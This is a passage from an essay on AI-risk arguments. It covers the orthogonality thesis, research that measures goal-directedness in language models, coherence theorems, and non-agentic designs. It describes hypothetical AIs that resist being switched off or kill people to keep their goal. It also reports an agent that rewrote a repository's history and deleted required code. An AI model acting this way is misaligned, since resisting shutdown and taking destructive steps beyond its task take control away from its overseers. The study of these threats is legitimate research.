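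Bostrom also discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who books all his dental work for Tuesdays, and he would then count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense, which covers only the planning.

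### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis when "intelligence" has this meaning but deny that it supports the conclusion that AI threatens humanity's existence. In their reading, the standard argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

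Some critics argue that the case for expecting harm from a capable AI system uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality premise, that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. The premise that people would lose control of a more intelligent system is about general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. General intelligence includes the ability to ask whether an end is worth pursuing. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

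Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. Both could be about general intelligence. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the revised ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it is a poor way to spend a life. It would be odd if a machine that far surpassed people in virtually every domain could not do the same.

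Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Game-playing programs already have this to a superhuman degree, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only because its planning also covers its power supply and its off switch. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that could escape human control would have to be like the general, and they see no reason why it would not also reflect on its own goals.

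Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if it is switched off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

The example of the general supports them less than it seems to. A general who gives up a battle to win the war has changed an instrumental goal to serve a final one, and can do so brilliantly without asking whether the war is worth winning. "General" intelligence can also be instrumental. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines it as the ability to reach many different goals in many different settings, and this definition would work in both premises.

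The five-premise argument avoids the ambiguity by relying on capability throughout. But its defenders still have to explain why a system capable enough to overpower people would not also revise its goals. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argued that a machine that was superhumanly good at achieving goals in the world at large could escape human control, whatever its goal.

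Häggström considers four reasons why a superintelligent machine might keep a bad goal: it cannot reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but fails to act on the new ones. He rejects the first because a superintelligence could do whatever people can, and the last because an AI's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect, and mainly argues that reflection would rarely lead it to revise its goal.

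A paperclip maximiser would keep its goal for the same reason that the smile counter did not adopt a better one. If it considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and its present goal would nearly always produce more.

In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser would change its own goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy any paperclips the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

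Häggström answers the Go example by distinguishing being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. The program can consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "utility" means games won, the claim is false, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to believe it, just as a more intelligent person is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

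The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising machine could not rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

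His argument works for an agent that judges everything, including its own goals, by one fixed goal, but it does not show that a trained AI would be such an agent. Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want, but an AI that acquired its goals in training might be confused too.

He also makes a concession about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. His argument would mostly fail if three things were true: such truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Häggström calls this package the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but he does not rule it out. If it had a 30% chance of being true, and the risk of catastrophe were 10% if it were false, a risk of at least 7% would remain. (These figures are also invented.)

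Even if the package were true, people might not be safe. Häggström cites a possibility Bostrom raised, that only pleasure has objective value. A moral superintelligence might then turn all matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a middle position, that reflection might lead machines towards one of a limited number of stable goals, depending on where they start. Designers could not then give a machine any goal they liked, but they could try to start it near a good one.

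### Whether a superintelligence would have to be moral

The third part of Häggström's package comes from moral internalism. In its strong form, this view holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Many internalists hold a weaker version that applies only to agents who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal, which a machine might not meet. The philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

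Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on what people ought to do and feel no inclination to do any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. They would treat a machine that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips the same way, so internalism affects how we should describe such a machine but does not rule it out.

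Dung's point makes Häggström's package harder to defend. If knowing a moral truth includes being moved by it, an extremely intelligent machine might still lack this knowledge. If someone can know a moral truth without being moved by it, the machine might have the knowledge and not care. Either way, anyone who relies on the package has to explain why an intelligent machine would be motivated by moral truths.

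Dung answers Müller and Cannon in much the same way. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, yet have no motive to change its goals to match. One objection is that people do change their final goals after reflection. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This is unconvincing, since hunger strikers decide on reflection to stop eating. Dung also suggests that AI may differ from people because training sets its goals separately from its ability to reason. That is more plausible, but it depends on how developers train AI.

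### Pinker's two claims

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) accepts in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that AI's dangers are real, but warns that predictions of doom may be counterproductive. He has made two claims about intelligence that are hard to reconcile.

Pinker's first claim is that intelligence and motivation are distinct. He wrote in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argued that people want to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed machine need not share that desire. In a 2020 conversation with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute, he said that the orthogonality thesis was just a fancy name for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. On this point he agrees with Bostrom, who also warned against expecting machines to have human motives.

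Pinker's second claim is that a machine that pursues one goal and ignores everything else is stupid. In the Popular Science article, he wrote that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an addition to it. In *Steven Pinker* (2018), a Quillette interview, he called a single-minded paperclip-maker "artificially stupid". But if intelligence is independent of goals, it is hard to see how a machine's goal could make it unintelligent.

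One way to reconcile the claims is to distinguish the content of goals from their number. Intelligence might leave open what a system's goals are, but require it to balance several of them. This is consistent, but it does not make the system safe, because a machine could balance paperclips against staples and drawing pins with great finesse. In the conversation with Pinker, Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring, because several goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures. In the simplest case, the ranking is a weighted sum:

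U = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ

Each G measures success at one goal, and each w is its weight. Anything that affects none of the Gs has no effect on U. A dam controller might balance the water level, electricity output and repair costs, and still flood a village because none of its goals covers the villagers. Russell added that people would not think to mention some things, such as the colour of the sky.

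The second claim is better read as a prediction about engineers. Pinker told Russell that car designers do not aim only for speed, since they also install brakes and a steering wheel. In the 2018 Quillette interview, he said that no technologically sophisticated society would invent and empower a single-minded paperclip-maker. On this reading, the two claims are compatible. Intelligence does not determine a machine's goals, but competent designers will give it many goals and test it before they let it control anything. Pinker would then accept that a narrow-minded superintelligence is possible but deny that people are likely to build one and put it in charge.

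Pinker's later interview with Quillette, *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023), supports this reading. He said that "motivation is independent of calculation" and again called single-goal systems stupid, but added that a single neural network trained to achieve one goal could be stupid in this way. He expected hybrid systems instead, with explicit goals and constraints that people could inspect.

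This was a significant concession, because today's leading systems are neural networks, and their developers cannot determine their goals just by inspecting them. Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish, much as Mitchell does. If Pinker's claim is about what engineers will do, he needs evidence about their methods, which a definition of intelligence cannot provide.

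### A chess engine, an addict and a scholar of duelling

Three examples help test these definitions. The first is an ordinary chess engine. The second is a brilliant addict who charms doctors, forges prescriptions and robs his mother to pay for heroin. The third is a historian who knows exactly which insults once obliged a gentleman to fight a duel, but feels no obligation to fight one.

| | Skill at reaching given ends | Ability to reflect on ends | Ability to balance many ends |
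|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Superb, but only at chess | None | None beyond the game |
| Brilliant addict | High in many settings | Present, often with regret | Poor |
| Historian of duelling | High | Present | Normal |

The board-game engine shows that a system can be highly skilled and have a single goal when its skill is limited to the game. Müller and Cannon are right that we can infer little from this about a system that understands the wider world.

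Häggström's example of an addict who robs his mother is a better test. He offers it as one of the closest human approximations to a paperclip maximiser's dedication. By Pinker's second claim this man is a fool, but he is still a danger to his mother. He may also reflect on his life, resolve to stop, and rob her again the next day, so the ability to reflect on a goal does not guarantee a change in behaviour. But the comparison is imperfect, because addicts usually care about other things too, and some recover partly for that reason.

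The historian understands the duelling code perfectly without accepting it. A moral realist could reply that this code is false, and that true morality would motivate anyone who understood it. Dung's unmoved professor is meant to be a harder case for the realist, who has to say either that the professor understands morality and doesn't care, or that the professor's understanding lacks something that intelligence did not supply.

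### What training is likely to favour

These examples support the possibility claim, but they give little evidence about which goals training will produce. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, and he cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, a highly intelligent system might be sensitive to morality by default, and removing that sensitivity might damage its other abilities.

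Dung answers that moral sensitivity is an ability and need not come with moral goals. This defends the possibility claim well but does not fully answer Railton. If moral abilities and moral motives usually develop together, a system with only the abilities could be possible but rare.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario separates intelligence from values. Values shape evolved intelligence, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But these values serve the organism itself and can harm others, as a fox's need for food harms hens. If AI is similar, its goals will not be arbitrary, but they could still be dangerous.

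On the other side, Dung points to reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function if the rewards are not too rare, and even a sophisticated model can learn to maximise a video-game score. This suggests that skill and goals can vary independently. Dung treats the reward function as the system's final goal, but the agent that hoarded keys shows that training can produce a different one. This makes it harder for designers to choose a system's goal, but it is no reason to think that skill would correct a bad goal.

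Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. A system rewarded only for making paperclips might never learn enough about people to outwit them. Language models get much of their breadth from predicting human writing, which is full of human concerns, before developers train them with rewards. Present methods therefore seem unlikely to produce a pure paperclip maximiser. It is much easier to imagine a system whose goals are close to ours but leave out something important, and the argument from a narrow objective requires only such a system.

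## How goal-directedness is defined and measured apart from capability

A system whose goals leave out something important will do little harm if it hardly pursues those goals. Premise 3 is that a very capable system will be goal-directed enough to plan for its objective. To test this premise, researchers need to measure goal-directedness separately from capability.

Success at a task depends on capability as well as goal-directedness, so success alone does not show how goal-directed a system is. A beginner in French who spends the afternoon with a dictionary may make as many mistakes in translating a letter as a fluent speaker who never rereads, although the beginner tried much harder. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) aimed to measure only the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given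 goal".

Researchers can check whether a goal predicts what a system does, compare its behaviour with the best possible behaviour, or look for goals and plans inside it. Each approach gives different results for a thermostat, a chess engine and a language model playing a character.

### Goals that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program. An opponent did better to assume that the machine had certain information and the goal of winning, and then work out its most reasonable move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he later argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires.

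This seems to count far too many things as having goals. Dennett's own example is a lectern that wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes that it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, so the goal adds nothing. A thermostat is a borderline case. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough, but an engineer who knows the wiring can predict this equally well. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests the stricter condition that no single mechanical explanation should cover the same behaviour. An animal meets this condition because it seeks food in many ways, in response to many cues, but a simple thermostat does not.

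Dennett preferred to treat the difference between a simple thermostat and a system that really has goals as one of degree. The thermostat's mechanism could also control the water level in a tank. If the thermostat had eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would be hard to imagine it doing anything except heating rooms. Dennett also denied that goals exist only in the observer's mind. He argued that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether its predictions come true is a matter of fact.

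Dennett's account works well for a language model playing a character. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies it to a language agent whose character description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and that goal made sense of the agent's behaviour. But the goal may belong to the character rather than the model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares language models to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly on request. If a user asks a model to play a miser, a love of money will predict its lines only until the user ends the game. The goal of doing what the prompt asks predicts its behaviour both during and after the game, so it is the better attribution by Dennett's test. If the model kept hoarding money after the game, we would have reason to attribute the love of money to the model itself.

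MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They take a candidate utility function and construct policies (rules for choosing actions) that achieve each possible level of utility but are otherwise as random as possible. They then find the policy that best predicts the system, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing. For a single choice among n options, the score is

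max E[log p(action)] − log(1/n),

where p(action) is the probability that a policy gives to the action the system takes, and the maximum is over the constructed policies. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50 and a random guess has −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

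The score depends on what the goal is about. A system whose actions follow predictably from its inputs gets the highest possible score for the goal of acting exactly as it does, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it outputs. For a system that takes instructions, they recommend including the instruction in the goal, which would suit the model playing a miser. A more serious limitation is that we can't learn from the score why the mouse misses the cheese a fifth of the time. It may not care much about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell.

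Behaviour can also fit a goal by accident, as when a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes the rock by requiring that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold, so it fails the test. It passes if we count its designers as part of the system, since they would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. The paper makes much the same point about most trained networks, which would need retraining to adapt. A language model is harder to classify because its weights stay fixed while people use it, but it may well press a different button if the prompt explains that someone has swapped what two buttons do.

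### Comparing a system with the best policy

A natural way to measure goal-directedness is to compare a system's behaviour with an optimal policy, the one that best achieves the goal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a thermostat's policy as turning the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F, and notes that this may not be optimal. For example, if the radiators stay hot after the heater goes off, the room will overshoot that temperature. The thermostat then scores lower because of a design limitation that is unrelated to its goal-directedness.

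The error can be much larger for a chess engine. A weak engine may use all its allotted time on every move and still play badly. Even if it is using its full capability to win, comparing it with perfect play would understate its goal-directedness. For the language model, the score depends on which goal the researcher is measuring. A model that convincingly plays an incompetent burglar should score low if the goal is burglary and high if the goal is acting.

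*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) avoids a direct comparison with the optimum. It generates policies by two methods, one more goal-directed than the other, and takes the ratio of how likely each method is to produce the system's policy. But this still doesn't separate what a system can do from how far it applies itself. Everitt and colleagues do this by comparing each system with what its own capabilities would allow:

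goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and its measurements of the blocks are unreliable. Random choices give towers that average 15.0 cm. If the model made full use of its measuring skill, its towers would average 17.0 cm, but they average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness score is (16.2 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 0.6. The score does not penalize the model for its limited measuring skill, so the calculation uses 17.0 cm rather than the 17.4 cm that perfect measurements might allow.

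A score of 1 therefore means a system does as well as it can, even if it does badly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the system's capabilities. The weak chess engine would now correctly score close to 1.

### Language models and wooden blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. There were four main tasks:

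| Task | What the model had to do | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers, despite random moves and distracting text | The same three skills, and carrying out a building plan |
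| Combined | Plan and Execute, but with heights the model had to measure | All five skills |

The researchers first gave each model the subtasks on their own to find out what it would achieve if it fully used its skills. For the two-block tower, they measured the model's errors when its only job was to estimate a height. In each simulation, they added errors of this size to the blocks' true heights, chose the two blocks that looked tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting.

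Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that involved measuring was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at carrying out a plan for building a tower when that was the whole job, but did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. More skilled models did not reliably score higher in this small group, but that does not settle whether more capable systems in general become more goal-directed.

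The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The readings had a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so averaging several gave a better estimate. If one block is 9.0 cm tall and another is 8.5 cm, a single reading of each will put them in the wrong order about 34% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each cuts this to about 11%.

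In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. It was able to do better, since in a run of the simpler two-block task it measured the two blocks that looked tallest four times each and the others once each, and built the best possible tower.

Language models often do worse with long text, which might explain the drop on larger tasks. To check this, the researchers took the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so text length is not the full explanation. Poor planning is another possibility. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might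 not be the best.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test where a tower collapsed at a certain height and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait, at least across tasks with blocks.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the two-block task improved its towers, mostly when there were five blocks, but they remained well short of what its skills allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in five models. When a prompt described a task as meaningless or futile, the models wrote less, and a language model used as a judge rated their answers lower for effort and quality. Prompts meant to motivate the models,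 such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects.

Everitt and colleagues ran their experiments in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all eight that they tested. They also left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because these models often made up the environment's replies. Some newer models let users choose how much effort to apply, but more effort does not necessarily serve the goal better. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that agents on higher settings check their work more without reliably getting better results. In one case, a model passed a task on a lower setting but failed it on the maximum setting, because it rewrote the history of a software repository and removed a part that the task required it to keep.

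### Looking inside the system

The remaining approach is to look for the goal inside the system. A thermostat contains a very simple goal, its set temperature, but no plan for reaching it. A conventional chess engine contains explicit plans, and its programmers can print the lines of play it is evaluating and the value it assigns to each. Nobody wrote a language model's plans, so researchers use probes, which are small programs trained to predict something, such as the position of a target, from the model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers as it runs).

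Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined probes with behavioural tests. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model could see the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. Its moves were optimal about 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest, and they were optimal less often as the researchers added walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

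Keys distracted the model even when it didn't need them. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Langosco and colleagues' agent hoarded keys because keys had been scarce in its training mazes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that their model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt did not always override this association.

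The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. They identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but they were poor at finding walls. The researchers then worked out the best move on the recovered map. About 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore be sensible moves toward the goal based on an inaccurate map.

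Probing adds to a behavioural score because it can suggest what the model took to be true when it made a particular mistake, whereas Everitt and colleagues infer a model's skills from separate subtasks. But the evidence is weaker than the 58% figure suggests. Overall, the recovered map matched 82.5% of the model's moves, while the real grid matched about 87%. The researchers attribute the gap to forcing a blurred map to give one position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the match rose above that of the real grid, but this also gave more moves a chance to count as right.

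The model's activations also contained traces of plans. After the model had reasoned about a grid, a probe could predict its first move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were easier to recover from activations recorded before it reasoned. A probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. The map became less accurate as the next move became clearer, falling from about 75% accuracy before reasoning to 60% afterwards.

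The researchers have not yet shown that the model acts on the information the probes detect. Its choice of move did not change when they altered the activations in a single layer, only when they altered every layer at once at certain points in the text. The goal was also in the prompt, so the researchers used the probes to find the position of a known target, and the probes were not designed to find a goal that nobody had given the model. If a probe found a gangster's plans inside a model playing a gangster, we still wouldn't know whether the model would keep those plans after the role-play ended.

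Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their example, a mouse's run through a maze may fit wanting cheese in general, wanting this piece of cheese, or just wanting to stop being hungry. Examining a system's internals may not settle which goal it has, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and a mouse that reliably finds cheese may represent it only as something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe given a network's weights did no better than chance at identifying which task the network had learned.

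The probe result is limited because Arghal and colleagues read the activations of one model as it worked, which is easier than reading the raw weights of many models. The objection about cheese is stronger, and it applies to any claim to have found a system's one true goal. It applies less to a score for a stated goal on a stated task. For example, there is a definite answer to whether a model told to build a tall tower makes full use of its measuring skill, even if nobody can say what the model's "real" goal is.

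### Dull tasks and trained ones

Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model can then score low because it is pursuing those other goals.

Suppose training has left a model with a goal that gives 1 point for each centimetre of tower and subtracts 0.1 for each reading (these figures are invented). With 5 readings, it builds a tower of 16.2 cm and gets 16.2 − 0.5 = 15.7 points. With 25 readings, it would build one of 17.0 cm but get only 17.0 − 2.5 = 14.5. It stops after 5 and scores 0.6 for goal-directedness towards tall towers, even though it chose the better of these two plans by its own combined goal. If its developers had heavily rewarded tall towers and not brevity, the same model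 might have taken all 25 readings.

Effort also seems to vary with the kind of task. When Nahum and colleagues asked models how motivated they were to do various tasks, the models gave high ratings to coding and low ones to repetitive jobs, such as counting to a billion. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session and were moderately correlated with how well it did, though they need not reflect any feeling.

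The best evidence against this reading is that the models kept roughly the same order on all of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, as they would if each applied itself equally to every task. But all those tasks involved blocks, and the order could stay the same even if every model worked much harder at programming than at stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing goal-directedness as a general trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields. Until someone does that, a model's failure to remeasure a block is weak evidence about how persistently it would work on failing software if its developers had spent months rewarding it for getting software to pass its tests.

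## Whether more capable systems become more goal-directed

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models and found that the more skilled ones were not reliably more goal-directed. Omohundro's point about wasted resources suggests that more capable systems should eventually become more goal-directed, because whatever improves an agent's performance will tend to make it behave more like an expected-utility maximiser. If that is right, premise 3 follows from capability alone; otherwise it depends on what people build and how they train it.

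### Paying to go round in circles

Omohundro's traveller with circular preferences among cities wasted only time and energy. In a money pump, somebody else collects what the agent loses. Suppose a trading program prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with C and $100. A dealer offers it B in exchange for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1. The program accepts all three trades and ends up with C again, but only $97. After 33 rounds of these trades, it has $1 left.

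A program that ranked the paintings A, B, C would pay $2 to get from C to A and then stop trading. Getting from there to expected utility takes a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among gambles that meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
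- **Transitivity.** Its preferences do not run in circles.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third gamble into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers.

For any agent that meets all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when A has the higher expected utility. According to the coherence argument, a clever opponent could lead an agent that breaks these conditions into a sure loss, as the dealer did. A powerful AI would not accept sure losses, so it would meet the conditions and act as an expected-utility maximiser. This could happen without anyone intending it, because if developers keep the systems that perform best, they will discard those that accept sure losses.

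In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith names Yudkowsky as a strong proponent of this reasoning, but is very sceptical of it himself.

### What the theorem leaves open

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion predicts almost nothing. The theorem does not restrict what a utility function can be about. It can cover whole histories of the world, including everything the agent does. For any rule of behaviour π, we can define

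U(history) = 1 if the agent follows π throughout, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever policy π an agent follows, it maximises the corresponding utility function U. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises the function that values its twitches. The trading program also maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it makes every swap, and by that measure it lost nothing. MacDermott and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to score how goal-directed a system is towards the goal of acting exactly as it does.

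The program's trades count as a loss only if we assume that it cares about money and paintings and not about trading. We can fairly assume this about a system whose developers rewarded it for profit, but the prediction then depends mostly on the reward and very little on the theorem.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that none of the results cited in this debate proves what the coherence argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, covers only agents that meet its conditions. Thornley concentrated on one of these conditions, completeness. A booking assistant might have no preference between a lakeside hotel and a city hotel, and still have none when the lakeside hotel costs $50 more. This is a gap in its preferences, since an indifferent assistant would prefer the city hotel once the lakeside hotel cost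 more. Someone could exploit the gap by persuading the assistant to swap its lakeside booking for the city hotel, and then to swap back at the higher price. The assistant can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Because it gave up the lakeside room at the lower price, it refuses the same room at the higher price and stays in the city. It suffers no sure loss, even though its preferences are still incomplete and so don't meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

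In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales also concluded that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails, but he thought the way it fails helps show how to model advanced AI.

Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. We would predict its behaviour badly if we assumed it was minimising the number of lies. We could still describe it with a utility function, but the function would have to change from moment to moment. On Monday, for example, it would penalise only Monday's lies. Carlsmith points out that the theorems don't mention time, so it's unclear why they would rule this out.

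An agent whose scruples make its preferences inconsistent may be worse off for them, and Carlsmith asks by how much. People who want to succeed usually gain more from energy or charm than from making their preferences consistent enough to avoid money pumps. The same may be true of AI. For example, if inconsistent preferences cost a hypothetical trading system $3 a day and better forecasts would earn it $3,000, its developers would work on the forecasts. The comparison would change in a market full of opponents looking for such inconsistencies, because an opponent who found one could exploit it until the system ran out of money.

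Pressure to perform probably removes a system's blatantly circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, about the things it is rewarded for. But an agent without such preferences may care only about the next hour, or refuse certain actions whatever the benefit. Even an expected-utility maximiser might have a utility function that covers only the conversation it is in. The coherence argument therefore doesn't show that a capable system will plan far ahead for a paperclip-like objective.

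### Services and predictors

A system might also be very capable without having preferences about the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea by describing advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. For example, one service might draft designs for a bridge, while others check the loads and estimate the cost, and people choose among the results. Together the services could do what people expect of a superintelligent agent, including developing new services.

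In a forum comment, Drexler criticised AI safety researchers for assuming that every sufficiently capable problem-solver must resemble an animal. Unlike AI systems, animals descend from creatures that had to survive as single bodies in order to reproduce. He added that even the rational agent of economic theory began as an idealised human being. He accepts that AI systems could be like us but argues that they need not be. Even if he is right, people might still combine separate AI services into an agent. For example, a program that ordered designs, hired contractors and kept revising its plans until a bridge was standing would be an agent, even if none of the services it used were agents.

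The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI", a single system that would not be an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes training it to explain events and estimate their probability rather than to pursue a goal. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared it to the laws of physics, which have no preference about how things turn out, so a good enough simulation of them would be trustworthy. The system is modeled on a theoretical scientist, who tries to understand the data but does not run experiments. According to Fortune (2026), it would not try to persuade, flatter or please anyone.

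Today's language models learn to continue text as a person would. Bengio wants to train a model to estimate whether statements are true. If a document contains the sentence "this medicine is harmless", a language model predicts what the writer will write next. Bengio's system should treat the sentence as evidence and estimate how likely the medicine is to be harmless.

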